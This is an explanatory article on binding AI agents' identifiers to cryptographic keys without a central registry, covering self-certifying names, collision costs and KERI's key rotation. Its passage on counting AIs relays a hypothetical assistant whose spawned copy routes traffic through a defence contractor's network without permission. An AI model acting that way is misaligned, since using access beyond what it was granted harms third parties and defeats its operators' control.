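# Self-certifying identifiers for AI agents: binding identity to a key without a central registry

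## What does it mean to bind an AI agent's identity to a key?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone, such as calling other software, buying things and exchanging messages with other agents. Agents that deal with strangers over a network need a way to tell who sent a message. The common approach is to give each agent an identifier, a string that refers to it, and bind that identifier to a cryptographic key that the agent uses to sign its messages. Usually an administrator vouches for this binding. If a single body's records decide which key or party an identifier belongs to, that body is a central registry. A self-certifying identifier doesn't need one, because anyone can compute it from the key to check that the two match. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) Design* (Samuel Smith, 2019) describes a protocol built on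 such identifiers and adds a way to keep an identifier when its key changes.

Suppose a buyer's agent is looking for 200 office chairs and receives three validly signed offers from seller agents going by A, B and C. A's offer mentions a discount that A promised yesterday. Before accepting anything, the buyer's agent has to determine whether the agent now writing as A is the same one that wrote yesterday. It also has to determine whether A, B and C are separate parties, or whether one firm sent all three offers to make its middling price look good next to two bad ones.

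### Keys, signatures and hashes

A key pair consists of a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The private key is essentially a very large random number. Software calculates the public key from it with a one-way function, which is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. To sign an offer, A's software runs the text and the private key through a signing algorithm, which returns a short string called the signature. The buyer's software then runs the text, the signature and the public key through a checking algorithm, which returns yes or no. If anyone has changed a digit of the price in transit, the result is no.

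A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. It also comes from a one-way function, but it involves no secret and anyone can calculate it from the data. Changing a single bit of the input changes the hash, so two people whose hashes match can be confident that they hold the same data.

Smith calculates that an attacker with a million of the fastest supercomputers would need about 8.6 billion years to search all 2¹²⁸ possible values of a secret with 128 bits of randomness. The calculation takes an exaflop to be 2⁵⁰ operations a second, but it is roughly 2⁶⁰, so the correct figure is nearer 8 million years. The search is still impractical. Quantum computers would require longer secrets, but an attacker today does better to steal the key, trick someone into revealing it, or exploit a leak in the machine that does the signing.

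A valid signature therefore shows only that whoever or whatever signed this exact text had the use of the private key. It does not show when the text was signed, so an eavesdropper can resend yesterday's offer today and the signature will still be valid. Sequence numbers in the messages guard against this, as does a challenge, in which the buyer's agent sends a fresh random string and asks A to sign it.

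### Three links, and who vouches for them

Smith describes an identity system as a set of links between a key pair, an identifier and a controller. The controller is whoever holds the private keys that currently govern the identifier.

The link between controller and key is only as strong as the controller's ability to keep the private key secret. Trust over IP's *KERI specification* (2026), the current statement of the protocol, leaves the storage method open, with suggestions ranging from a guarded safe in a coal mine to a piece of paper.

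Most problems arise in linking the key to the identifier. The buyer's agent receives a message from "A" and needs A's public key to check it. If an attacker gets the agent to accept the attacker's public key as A's, the attacker's signatures will pass every check, even if the signature scheme is secure.

Then there is the link between identifier and controller: whoever uses the name "A" should be the party with the right to use it.

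The web secures all this with domain names and certificate authorities. Suppose A's operator trades as seller-a.example, a domain name it rents. The operator generates a key pair and applies to a certificate authority, an organisation whose certificates browsers and other software accept. The authority checks that the operator controls the domain, then signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to that name. The buyer's agent checks the authority's signature on the certificate, then uses the public key in it to check the offer.

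The authority signs the certificate with its own key, so a valid signature proves only that the authority asserted the match between name and key. The match itself is "merely asserted", in the words of Trust over IP's specification. An attacker who fools the authority can get a false certificate that passes every test. Smith lists ways to do this, including hijacking a domain's records and corrupting internet routes so that the authority's check of who controls a domain reaches the attacker's machine. A study that Smith cites found most domains open to the routing attack, but that evidence dates from 2021 or earlier, and the odds may be quite different now. Even if the attacks are now less likely to succeed, the buyer's agent still has to trust the internal procedures of an organisation that it cannot inspect.

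Smith acknowledges that Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that authorities issue, has had some success. It helps people notice a false certificate, but only after an authority has issued it. Key changes are another problem, because nothing in the new certificate connects the new key to the old one. When A's operator replaces a key, the buyer's agent has to rely on the authority's claim that both keys belong to A.

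Smith also objects to the power administrators have over names. An operator who rents a name builds a reputation under an identifier that an administrator can take away. Smith proposes computing the identifier from the public key instead, so that arithmetic secures the link between the two and whoever holds the private key, and no one else, controls the identifier.

One drawback is that a string computed from a key refers to nobody in particular, whereas a domain name often refers to a business that a person can recognise. The specification also states that the approach reduces the security problem to key management. An operator who is careless with keys has no administrator to appeal to.

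Smith usefully distinguishes decentralisation, which concerns who has control, from distribution, which concerns where the machines are. The domain name system runs on servers all over the world, yet one organisation, IANA, administers it. Similarly, a registry of AI agents with copies in forty countries would still be central if one company decided its entries. Control over certificates is somewhat decentralised because there are many certificate authorities, but this does not strengthen the link between key and identifier. It arguably weakens the link, since two authorities can vouch for different keys under the same name and the recipient cannot calculate which one is right.

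### What is different about agents

Engineers designed these systems for websites and the people who run them. It is less clear what an AI agent's identifier should refer to. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context and memory, as distinct from the model or software it runs. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*, a review of about 80 sources, that an operator can copy a model, a software image or an access key indefinitely, and that no cryptographic test distinguishes the copies. One configuration of an agent may run as thousands of processes at once. By default, many agents keep no memory between tasks, and some last for a single function call.

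Agents also create other agents. In the law article *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant in 2030 that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the home internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and one of the many agents involved routes traffic through a defence contractor's network without permission. Months later, the logs contain an entry from "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody claims, and some of the other agents no longer exist. The scale is plausible, since Kimi K2.5, an existing model cited in the article, can direct up to 100 sub-agents. A signature would have helped the investigators, because any program can write a name in a log, but how much depends on how many of the agents held the same key.

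In practice, many agents have no key of their own. They use an access token, a string that a service accepts as permission from whoever presents it, and they often share it. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. When asked how an agent's identity appears when it acts, 43% said their organisation used shared service accounts, 36% said agents had a dedicated identity, and 31% said agents ran under a human user's identity (the answers overlap). Otsuka and colleagues cite another survey, by the software vendor Gravitee, in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared credentials of this sort.

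The survey's headline figure needs more care. In Baron's report, 68% of organisations could not "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from humans'. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), the press release for the survey, omits "very". In the same survey, 69% of respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever triggered them. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The answers about shared accounts are harder to slant because they report what organisations do. If A, B and C all used one shared token, a service's log would show one customer.

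### Four questions in one word

"Is this the same A as yesterday?" sounds like a single question. The word "identity" covers at least four:

- Did the same key sign both messages?
- Is the same agent instance running?
- Is this party different from the others?
- Who answers for what the agent does?

Policy documents tend to set several requirements for agent identity together, though one mechanism is unlikely to meet them all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for identifiers and credentials that establish "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". These should let a counterparty check whom it is dealing with, let investigators attribute actions afterwards, and help someone intervene when a system malfunctions.

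A signature check takes little computation and fully settles the question about the key. If both of A's messages verify under one public key, the same private key signed both.

A's key doesn't identify the running instance. Overnight, A's operator may have shut down yesterday's instance and started one or even fifty new ones with the same private key. Or yesterday's instance may have kept running with a replacement key. Where other agents know A only by its place in a workflow, the operator could even put a different agent in that place. This probably doesn't matter for the discount, as long as today's instance has yesterday's records and the operator will honour them. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) favours a similar identity model, which separates the logical agent from its current running presence. It describes extending identity to short-lived instances as needlessly complex and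 bad for privacy. But if one of the fifty copies read a malicious web page and began quoting false prices, an investigator would need to identify that particular instance.

Standards engineers have run into the same ambiguity. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a session at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. The main question was whether a client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. Existing practice had been imprecise about this.

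Keys help least in establishing whether A, B and C are different parties. Key pairs take almost no effort to make, so one operator can make three and sign an offer with each. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party presents many identities as if they were separate parties. All three signatures will verify and the public keys will differ, as they would for three honest firms. Otsuka and colleagues describe a variant in which hundreds of copies present a single credential to inflate their numbers in a vote or a reputation system. Counting distinct keys helps against this variant because the copies share one key, but it doesn't help when each copy has its own.

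It is also unclear where one party ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues would define a party by shared goals, using the example of twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's acts deters nobody. But if each twin is content so long as either of them succeeds, the law should treat the two as one. The buyer's agent can use a cruder test, whether one owner sets the prices for A, B and C, but no key contains that information.

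That leaves the question of who answers for the agent. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an agent's actions to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which tells agents apart as actors in their own right. They think thick identification is much harder. Thin identification is also hard, because people who might be liable have a reason to keep their agents difficult to trace.

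*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) further distinguishes ownership from delegation. Ownership settles which human is responsible for an agent, while delegation gives the agent certain permissions for a limited time. If A's authority to offer discounts expires, its owner stays the same. In that scheme, the owner's identifier issues a signed credential to the agent's identifier. This credential connects one key to another, but somebody still has to vouch that a particular person or firm is behind the owner's key. Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company for this purpose, run by AIs and owned by humans. Its founders would have to disclose the owners and publicly record any change, which amounts to a registry.

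Not every transaction needs all four answers. Flanagan notes that a service can establish that an agent has authority to act without learning who granted that authority, and worries about identifiers that let services link a person's dealings in different parts of life. A lasting key lets the buyer's agent recognise A next week. But if the buyer's agent signs its own enquiries with one lasting key, sellers who share records can link all the enquiries it has sent them.

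## How can an identifier prove which key belongs to it?

If A's name is computed from A's public key, the buyer's agent can match the name to the key without a certificate authority. *Escaping the evils of centralized control with self-certifying pathnames* (Mazières and Kaashoek, 1998) proposed such names for computer files. *Separating key management from file system security* (Mazières, Kaminsky et al., 1999) described a working version called SFS, a file system meant to span the internet.

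An SFS file name contains the address of the server that holds the file, followed by a 32-character hash of that address and the server's public key. The user's software fetches the server's key, recomputes the hash and compares the result with the hash in the name. If they match, the software has the right key. Anyone with an internet address could set up a server this way without registering with anybody.

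Mazières and colleagues deliberately did not specify how a user gets the file name. A coworker might send it, or a certification authority might publish it. Every later scheme has the same gap. The calculation connects a key to an identifier, but the buyer's agent still has to learn from another source which identifier is the right one.

Smith writes that few people used the idea at the time, though it kept reappearing in new systems. In 2005 the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised cryptographically generated addresses, in which part of a computer's network address is a hash of its public key. Tor, a network that hides where its users and servers are, gives servers "onion" addresses. In the current version, each address has 56 characters and encodes the server's whole public key.

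The same approach appears in did:key, one of the simplest kinds of decentralized identifier (DID). DIDs need no central issuer and follow a standard World Wide Web Consortium format with three parts: the letters "did", the name of a method, and a string that the method defines. Corella, Chuhan and Wojnas explain in *Decentralized identifiers* that the string in did:key is an encoded public key. Software can work out the key, and what the holder may use it for, from the identifier alone. Many other methods require a lookup on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together.

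### From key to identifier

Duda, Korczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, apply the idea to AI agents. Their proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing. It computes an agent's identifier from its public key P:

identifier = context || base32(ripemd160(sha256(P)))

The double bar means joining two strings. The calculation runs from the inside out:

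1. The hash function SHA-256 turns P into 256 bits.
2. A second hash function, RIPEMD-160, shortens those to 160 bits.
3. Base 32 encoding writes the 160 bits as text, one character for every five bits, which gives 32 characters.
4. The software puts the context in front. This is a short code for the type and size of the key, and in the draft's examples it is simply "1".

Bitcoin addresses use the same two hashes, so a Bitcoin example can illustrate the encoding. BSV Blockchain's *Technical background of Bitcoin addresses* gives a sample key whose double hash, in hexadecimal, is f54a5851e9372b87810a8e60cdd2e7cfd80b6e31. The hash's first five bits are 11110, or 30 in decimal. Duda and colleagues do not specify the exact alphabet, but a common one omits i, l, o and u because people misread or misuse them, and in that alphabet 30 is the letter y. Encoding the rest the same way and adding the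 context gives 1yn55gmf96wnrf08ahsgcvmq7szc0pvhh.

An SFS server that moves to a new address gets a new name, because the hash in its name includes the address. The hash in an agent's identifier here includes only the key, so the agent can move to another machine and keep its identifier.

Nobody can recover P from the identifier by reversing the hash, so either A sends P with its message or the buyer's agent looks it up. Duda and colleagues propose publishing keys in a directory such as the domain name system. If the directory returns the wrong key, the hash won't match and the buyer's agent can reject it. However, the recipient's handshake steps in the draft include fetching the key and checking the signature, but not repeating the hash, so a programmer who followed them literally would be trusting the directory.

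### Challenge and response

A matching hash shows that P is A's key. It does not show that the sender is A, because P is public and anyone who has seen it can send it. The sender still has to show that it can use the private key, which it does by answering a challenge:

1. A sends its identifier and P, and the buyer's agent checks the hash.
2. The buyer's agent sends back a nonce, a random number that it will never use again.
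3. A signs a message containing the nonce and the identifiers of both agents.
4. The buyer's agent checks the signature with P and confirms that the nonce is the one it just sent.

The nonce stops an eavesdropper from reusing an old signature. Including both identifiers in the signed text also prevents a relay attack. Suppose B tells the buyer's agent that it is A. When the nonce arrives, B opens its own conversation with the real A and sends A the same nonce as a challenge. If A signed only the nonce, B could forward the signature and pass as A. With both identifiers in the signed text, the buyer's agent can see that A was answering B.

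This proves that an agent holds the key at one moment, but an attacker might take over the connection a second later. Duda and colleagues therefore combine the signatures with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each agent picks a fresh secret number and sends the other a value calculated from it. Each then combines its own secret with the value it received, and both get the same session key, which an eavesdropper cannot compute. The session key protects the rest of the conversation.

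In this version, each agent signs a nonce it chose itself, which is weaker evidence of freshness than signing one chosen by the other agent. An attacker could resend A's old opening message, and the signature would verify. But the attacker doesn't know the secret number A used to create that message, so it can't compute the session key or continue the conversation. The recipient can also keep a list of recent nonces and refuse repeats.

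### The cost of a forgery

To impersonate A without A's private key, an attacker could look for a different key pair whose public key has the same 160-bit hash. Each attempt has a 1 in 2¹⁶⁰ chance of success, so the search takes about 2¹⁶⁰ attempts, or 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need roughly 5 × 10²² years. Impersonating any one of a billion agents would take a billion times fewer attempts, or about 2¹³⁰.

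The key is easier to attack than the hash. Smith notes that known attacks can recover a private key from its public key in about 2¹²⁸ steps if it is a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, a common type. That is also infeasible, but it means a longer hash would do little to prevent impersonation.

One party can much more easily find two keys of its own that share an identifier. Among n keys there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2¹⁶⁰, so a match becomes likely once n is around 2⁸⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁴. The same imaginary machine would need two weeks. Khovratovich describes a faster way to produce that many keys by repeatedly adding a fixed quantity to a starting key instead of generating each one afresh.

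The blockchain Ethereum also uses 160-bit addresses. In *EIP-3607*, Feist, Khovratovich and van der Wijden (2021) estimated that such a search was feasible for about $10 billion. They worried that an attacker could find a program and an ordinary account with the same address. The attacker could then publish the program, which looks safe, wait for people to put money into it, and spend the money with the account's private key. Ethereum adopted their fix, which rejects transactions from any address that holds a program.

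Duda and colleagues warn that a collision could enable impersonation, but an AI agent's operator can't choose someone else's identifier as the one that two keys match. It could use a matching pair to deceive people about its own identifier. Suppose an auditor confirms that the operator keeps one key in tamper-resistant hardware, and the auditor then signs a certificate that names only the identifier. The operator could sign with the other key, which it keeps on an ordinary laptop. It could also sign a contract with one key, then later produce the other and claim that the first was never its own. It wouldn't be worth spending billions to get out of an order for 200 chairs, but agents may come to control much more than that.

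Smith sets 128 bits of strength as the minimum for every step in making an identifier. The 160-bit hash falls well short of that against a search for two inputs with the same hash. KERI uses 256-bit hashes, which raise the work needed to find such a pair to about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Its identifiers are 44 characters long, compared with 33 for Duda and colleagues. The extra length seems to matter little when software reads the identifiers, so a new system seems to have little reason to choose the shorter hash.

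All these figures assume that the hash function has no exploitable weakness. SFS used SHA-1, another 160-bit function. In 1999, Mazières and colleagues could reasonably write that experts believed SHA-1 collisions were infeasible to find. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI found one in about 2⁶³ steps instead of 2⁸⁰.

### What the buyer's agent now knows

The buyer's agent can now verify on its own that the key behind A's identifier signed both yesterday's promise and today's offer, unless someone has completed one of these searches. It still can't determine who holds that key or what software is using it.

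The buyer's agent also doesn't know whether the offer is honest. In *Universal Identifier Theory*, Smith (2021) separates trust in who made a statement from trust in what it says, and argues that trust in what it says has to come from reputation. The signature identifies only a key holder, about whom the buyer's agent may know nothing else. For what the signature can't establish, Duda and colleagues fall back on recognisable domain names such as travel.booking.com.

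### Zooko's triangle

A person would struggle to remember 1yn55gmf96wnrf08ahsgcvmq7szc0pvhh, or to notice if a similar identifier replaced it. Someone who checks only the six characters after the context is checking 30 bits, which an attacker can match after about a billion attempts.

Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn (2001), in *Names*, conjectured that no system of names could be secure, free of a central authority and readable by humans at the same time. This conjecture is now known as Zooko's triangle. If a name is derived from a key, a recipient can calculate whether the two match, but such names look random. No calculation connects a name like "Acme Chairs" to a key, so somebody has to decide who gets the name. Wilcox-O'Hearn said he had not proved the conjecture and invited readers to refute it.

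Namecoin, a blockchain launched in 2011, is the usual counterexample to the conjecture. Whoever first registers a name on the ledger owns it, and the participating computers agree on the order of registrations without a central authority. This works as long as most of the computing power behind the ledger follows the rules. Corella and colleagues consider the conjecture disproved.

Namecoin worked badly in practice. In *An empirical study of Namecoin and lessons for decentralized namespace design*, Kalodner, Carlsten and colleagues examined about 120,000 registered names and found 28 that had nontrivial content and did not belong to squatters, people who register names hoping to resell them. Registration had become almost free, so little discouraged people from hoarding names. *Namecoin, squatting and decentralized solutions to Zooko's triangle*, a mailing-list post about these findings,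 suggests that the names were readable but perhaps not usable. The later Ethereum Name Service has done better. *Challenges in Decentralized Name Management* reports that it grew over its first four years but also had several security problems.

Smith makes a different objection, that Namecoin needs two kinds of identifier to get all three properties, because its users register readable names with the help of key-based identifiers. This hardly matters in Wilcox-O'Hearn's terms, because he asked for a system and Namecoin is one. But Namecoin depends on a single list that everyone consults, while a self-certifying identifier needs no list.

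Readable names can avoid the list if they are kept local. Wilcox-O'Hearn suggested "pet names", which a user's own software translates into key-based identifiers. In Smith's scheme, the controller of an identifier signs a statement adopting a readable name, which is valid only in connection with that identifier. Two sellers could therefore both be "Acme Chairs". The name would help a buyer who already knows the right identifier, but not one who is meeting both sellers for the first time.

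### Losing the key

The main defect of these identifiers is that they are computed from P, so A's identifier changes if its operator replaces the key pair. Duda and colleagues recommend that implementations support key replacement, but they don't explain how an identifier computed from the old key could carry over to an unrelated new one. A did:key identifier doesn't allow key replacement either.

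SFS had a partial remedy. A server's owner could leave a forwarding pointer at the old name, directing users to the new one. This works when the owner changes names voluntarily, but a thief with the old private key can send users somewhere else. Mazières and colleagues therefore added a revocation certificate, a message signed with the old key that marks the name as no longer safe to use. It overrides any forwarding pointer, and anyone can pass it on because recipients can check the signature themselves. However, it doesn't include a new name, and an owner who has lost the only copy of the key can't sign one.

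Smith advises abandoning an identifier that cannot change keys once someone may have stolen its private key. An agent that exists for a single task loses almost nothing by doing this, and Smith thinks such simple identifiers may even be preferable there. A seller that has spent two years building a reputation would have to rebuild it under a new identifier, which is why KERI adds a signed log of key changes. Without a log like this, A's operator could use the old key to sign a note introducing the new identifier, but the thief could sign one too.

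## How can an agent replace its keys and keep its identifier?

KERI has A's operator choose the next key in advance, so that a thief who has A's current key can't replace it with a key of their own. When the operator creates A's identifier, it generates two key pairs. It signs with one and keeps the other in reserve, publishing only a hash of the reserve public key. Only someone with the reserve private key can later replace the current key. Smith called this technique pre-rotation, since replacing keys is usually called "rotation".

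An identifier that can stay the same when its keys change in this way is called an autonomic identifier (AID). It has a key event log, which is a series of signed events that record its creation and every later change of keys. Each log covers a single identifier, so nobody has to maintain a shared ledger. Version 1.1 of Trust over IP's specification defines the format of each event.

### The inception event

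The first event in a log is the inception event. Trust over IP gives an example for an imaginary controller, Ean, whose inception event has thirteen fields:

| Field | Ean's value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| v | KERICAACAAJSONAAKp. | Protocol, version, text format and length |
| t | icp | Type of event, here inception |
| d | EPR7FWsN… | Hash of the event |
| i | EPR7FWsN… | Ean's identifier, the same as d |
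| s | 0 | Sequence number |
| kt | 2 | How many current keys must sign |
| k | three public keys | Current signing keys |
| nt | 2 | How many reserve keys must sign the next key change |
| n | three hashes | Hashes of the reserve public keys |
| bt | 3 | How many witnesses must confirm an event |
| b | four identifiers | Witnesses, services that sign receipts for Ean's events |
| c | DID | Settings |
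| a | empty | Hashes of outside data |

The signatures come after the event, and at least two of Ean's three current keys must sign. "DID" here stands for "Delegate-Is-Delegator", not "decentralized identifier".

Ean's full identifier is EPR7FWsN3tOM8PqfMap2FRfF4MFQ4v3ZXjBUcMVtvhmB. The initial E is a code for the hash function, and the other 43 characters encode a 256-bit hash of the event. The event contains its own hash, so Ean's software first fills the d and i fields with 44 # characters each, hashes the event, and then writes the identifier over the # characters. To check the identifier, a recipient puts the # characters back and repeats the calculation.

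Suppose an attacker tries to take over Ean's identifier by replacing one of the hashes in the n field with a hash of its own key. Changing even one bit gives the event a different hash, which makes it an inception event for a different identifier. The same happens if the attacker lowers the signing threshold from two to one or swaps a witness. To keep Ean's identifier, the attacker would have to find a different event with the same hash, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Unlike an identifier in the scheme of Duda and colleagues, which depends only on the key, Ean's identifier also depends on who can make the first key change.

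### Identifiers that cannot change keys

If the n field is empty, the identifier is non-transferable, which means its keys can never change and its log can contain no further events. The simplest non-transferable identifier is a public key with a short code in front. Ean's four witnesses have identifiers like this, so anyone can check a witness's receipt without fetching another log. If someone steals a witness's key, Ean replaces the witness.

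*AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, also uses the public key itself as the identifier for sub-agents that exist for a single task. Each identifier comes with an identity document with an expiry date.

KERI also lets a controller use a single public key as a transferable identifier, but this is weaker than using a hash of the whole inception event. A single-key identifier depends only on that key, so a thief with the matching private key could write a second inception event for the same identifier and list their own reserve keys in it.

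### A log of three events

Suppose that A's operator uses one key at a time. Call the public keys A₀, A₁, A₂ and A₃, and write H(A₁) for the hash of A₁. After two rotations the log contains:

| Event | Link to previous event | Current key | Hash of next key | Signed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, inception | none | A₀ | H(A₁) | A₀ |
| 1, rotation | hash of event 0 | A₁ | H(A₂) | A₁ |
| 2, rotation | hash of event 1 | A₂ | H(A₃) | A₂ |

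The buyer's agent knows A's identifier and has received an offer signed with A₂. It checks the log as follows:

1. It hashes event 0, compares the result with A's identifier, and checks the signature with A₀.
2. It checks that event 1 contains the hash of event 0, that the hash of A₁ matches the one in event 0, and that the signature on event 1 verifies with A₁.
3. It repeats those checks for event 2, using event 1 and A₂.
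4. It checks the signature on the offer with A₂.

A rotation doesn't use the outgoing key, so an operator who has lost the private key for A₁ can still move to A₂, which an SFS server's owner could not do. Losing the reserve key is worse, because A's operator could go on signing with the current key but could never replace it.

A controller can change other settings in the same event that rotates its keys. When Ean rotates keys, the new event reveals the three public keys whose hashes were in the inception event and publishes three new hashes. It also removes one witness, adds two, and raises the number of witnesses that must confirm an event from three to four.

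Hashing the reserve keys also protects them against quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out a private key from a common type of public key, but the reserve public key stays hidden behind its hash until the rotation, and quantum computers are not expected to make reversing the hash practical. If such a machine appeared without warning, A's operator could use the reserve key once, to rotate to a quantum-resistant signing key.

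*NostrAgent* (2026) proposes a rival system for AI agents, but rates KERI's key rotation as the strongest of those it compares. Its own system uses a simpler form of pre-rotation without witnesses, and the paper acknowledges that this makes conflicting logs harder to detect.

### Statements between key changes

Controllers can also add interaction events, which don't change the keys. These events contain seals, which are hashes of data stored elsewhere. A's operator could seal yesterday's discount promise without revealing it to anyone who reads the log.

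Suppose A's operator signed the promise with A₁ and has since moved to A₂. The buyer's agent can still find A₁ in the log and check the signature. But someone who steals the private key for A₁ today could sign another promise and backdate it. A seal distinguishes the genuine promise from a backdated one, because the seal's position in the log shows that the promise was made while A₁ was in force. Most offers for office chairs probably don't need this protection, but a two-year supply contract might.

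### When a thief has the current signing key

Trust over IP divides attacks into live attacks, which use keys from the latest key change, and dead attacks, which use keys that a later change has replaced.

In a live attack on A just after event 1, a thief copies the private key for A₁. The thief can then sign offers, answer challenges as A and add interaction events, but cannot add a rotation, because that requires the private key for A₂.

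Suppose the thief adds two forged interaction events, numbered 2 and 3. A's operator notices and signs a rotation that is also numbered 2. It links back to event 1 and reveals A₂. Normally the buyer's agent would keep the first version of event 2 that it received and reject any other, but a rotation can displace an interaction event. The agent moves the forged events to a disputed branch and continues the log from the rotation. Trust over IP calls this a superseding recovery. For an identifier that has no parent, three rules apply:

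- A rotation can displace an interaction event with the same number, unless another rotation already comes after that interaction event.
- A rotation cannot displace another rotation.
- An interaction event cannot displace anything.

If A's operator doesn't notice the forgeries and makes a routine rotation after them, as event 4, the forgeries stay in the log permanently because of the exception to the rule on displacing interaction events. It therefore makes sense to check the log for unfamiliar events before every rotation.

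A recovery rotation repairs the log but doesn't return money that a buyer has already paid to a thief. Trust over IP holds that the controller remains responsible for what a thief signed with its keys. That responsibility also limits abuse by a seller that regrets a sealed promise, pretends its key was stolen, and displaces the event. Buyers' agents that received the signed event still have it in the disputed branch. They can prove that the seller's key signed the promise, but not whether a thief was using the key.

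A controller can ban interaction events with a setting called "Establishment-Only". Every event then needs reserve keys, so a thief with the current signing key can't add anything to the log, but every seal also requires a key change. The thief can still sign ordinary messages, which never enter the log.

### Old keys

Each key in A's three-event log has two uses, which is a weakness. A₁ authorises event 1 as the reserve key, then signs A's offers until event 2.

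Suppose that after event 2 a thief finds the private key for A₁ in an old backup. The thief can write a rival version of event 1. The hash of A₁ still matches the one in event 0, and the signature verifies. The thief can put the hash of its own key in the rival event, choose its own witnesses, and then add as many events as it likes.

Anyone who already has the original event 1 will reject the rival, because one rotation cannot displace another. The thief has to find a buyer's agent that has never received the original and keep that agent from reaching any copy, which is called an eclipse attack. Trust over IP expects new events to spread within seconds, so attacks on old events should rarely succeed. This assumes that many independent services keep copies of logs, so a small seller whose log hardly anyone has fetched would have less protection.

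The operator can reduce the risk by using each reserve key only once, to authorise a rotation, and signing offers with a separate key. Someone who steals an old signing key then can't write a rival rotation. They can still write a rival interaction event, but they would need enough of A's witnesses to confirm it.

The private key for A₀ needs less protection than the one for A₁. A thief who steals it cannot write another inception event for the same identifier, because a different event would produce a different identifier, and cannot write event 1 without the private key for A₁. The operator can remove the remaining risk by preparing events 0 and 1 together and destroying the private key for A₀ before publishing either.

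### Reserve keys

The worst attack is the theft of a reserve key before its controller has used it. A thief who obtains the private key for A₃ can publish event 3, reveal A₃, and commit to a next key that only the thief holds. Witnesses don't help much, because a rotation can replace them. When A's operator publishes its own event 3, everyone who has seen the thief's version will treat the operator's as the forgery, leaving the thief in permanent control of A's identifier.

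The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) uses KERI to issue digital credentials to companies. Its *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework v4.0 Technical Requirements Part 1* (2026) states that if someone captures the reserve keys of an identifier with no parent, its owner can only abandon it and rebuild a reputation under a new one. KERI has no administrator who could return control of the identifier to its owner, whereas a certificate authority could issue a new certificate.

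Security therefore depends on guarding the reserve keys, which is easier than guarding signing keys. An agent that sends offers all day needs its signing key on a running, connected machine. The operator can keep the reserve key offline and use it once, at a time and place that a thief can't predict. For its own root identifier, GLEIF requires several keys in protected hardware at separate locations. It recommends changing signing keys at irregular intervals of six months to two years, and the key holders must keep the time and place of each change secret until afterwards.

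### Weighted thresholds

Splitting control among several keys protects against theft and loss. Ean's rule requires signatures from any two of three keys. KERI also lets a controller give each key a fractional weight, and the weights of the keys that sign must add up to at least 1.

Trust over IP gives the example of five keys with weights of ½, ½, ½, ¼ and ¼. Suppose three directors of A's company hold the ½ keys and two outside firms hold the ¼ keys. Any two directors can act without the firms, but a single director needs both firms to join in. The firms can't act without a director, because their weights add up to only ½.

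Current keys and reserve keys have separate weights, and a rotation must meet two thresholds. Enough of the old reserve keys must sign to authorise the change, and enough of the new current keys must sign for it to take effect. When the same keys serve both purposes, one set of signatures meets both thresholds.

A rotation also doesn't have to reveal every reserve key. If two directors authorise a change, the outside firms' keys can stay hidden, with their hashes copied into the next event. The firms might not need to act for years, until a director loses a key.

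### When someone else hosts the agent

An AI agent's owner often runs it on someone else's machine. The host needs a signing key so that the agent can work, but the owner may not want the host to control the identifier. In custodial rotation, the host holds the signing keys and the owner alone holds the reserve keys.

Trust over IP's example involves three successive hosts. The table writes the keys as K₀, K₁ and so on, to distinguish them from A's:

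| Event | Current keys | Signing weights | Reserve keys, published as hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | K₀, K₁, K₂ | ½, ½, ½ | K₃, K₄, K₅ |
| 1 | K₃, K₄, K₅, K₆, K₇, K₈ | 0, 0, 0, ½, ½, ½ | K₉, K₁₀, K₁₁ |
| 2 | K₉, K₁₀, K₁₁, K₁₂, K₁₃, K₁₄ | 0, 0, 0, ½, ½, ½ | K₁₅, K₁₆, K₁₇ |

At event 0, the first host holds K₀, K₁ and K₂ and can sign for the agent with any two of them. The owner holds K₃, K₄ and K₅ and gives the host only their hashes. The owner should check the inception event before using the identifier, because a dishonest host could have put in hashes of its own keys instead.

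At event 1, the owner moves the agent to a second host, which creates the keys K₆, K₇ and K₈. Two of the owner's three reserve keys must sign to authorise the change, and two of the new host's keys must sign to accept it. The first host doesn't have to agree or know about it. The owner's reserve keys appear in the list of current keys because the event has to reveal them, but their weight is 0, so they can't sign offers. The owner commits to K₉, K₁₀ and K₁₁ for the next change.

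Each reserve key authorises one rotation and never signs offers, so this arrangement also avoids the weakness in A's simpler log. Even if the first host keeps copies of K₀, K₁ and K₂, it cannot use them to write a conflicting version of event 1.

The current host can still sign anything until the owner removes it. The owner's power to replace the host is useful only if the owner notices something is wrong. Anyone reading the log can see that some keys authorise changes and others sign, but can't tell whether different parties hold the two kinds.

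### When one agent creates another

Custodial rotation lets an agent keep a single identifier as it moves between hosts. An agent that creates sub-agents needs to give each one its own identifier and show that it comes from the parent. KERI does this with delegated identifiers, and the parent must record its approval of their creation and key changes in its own log.

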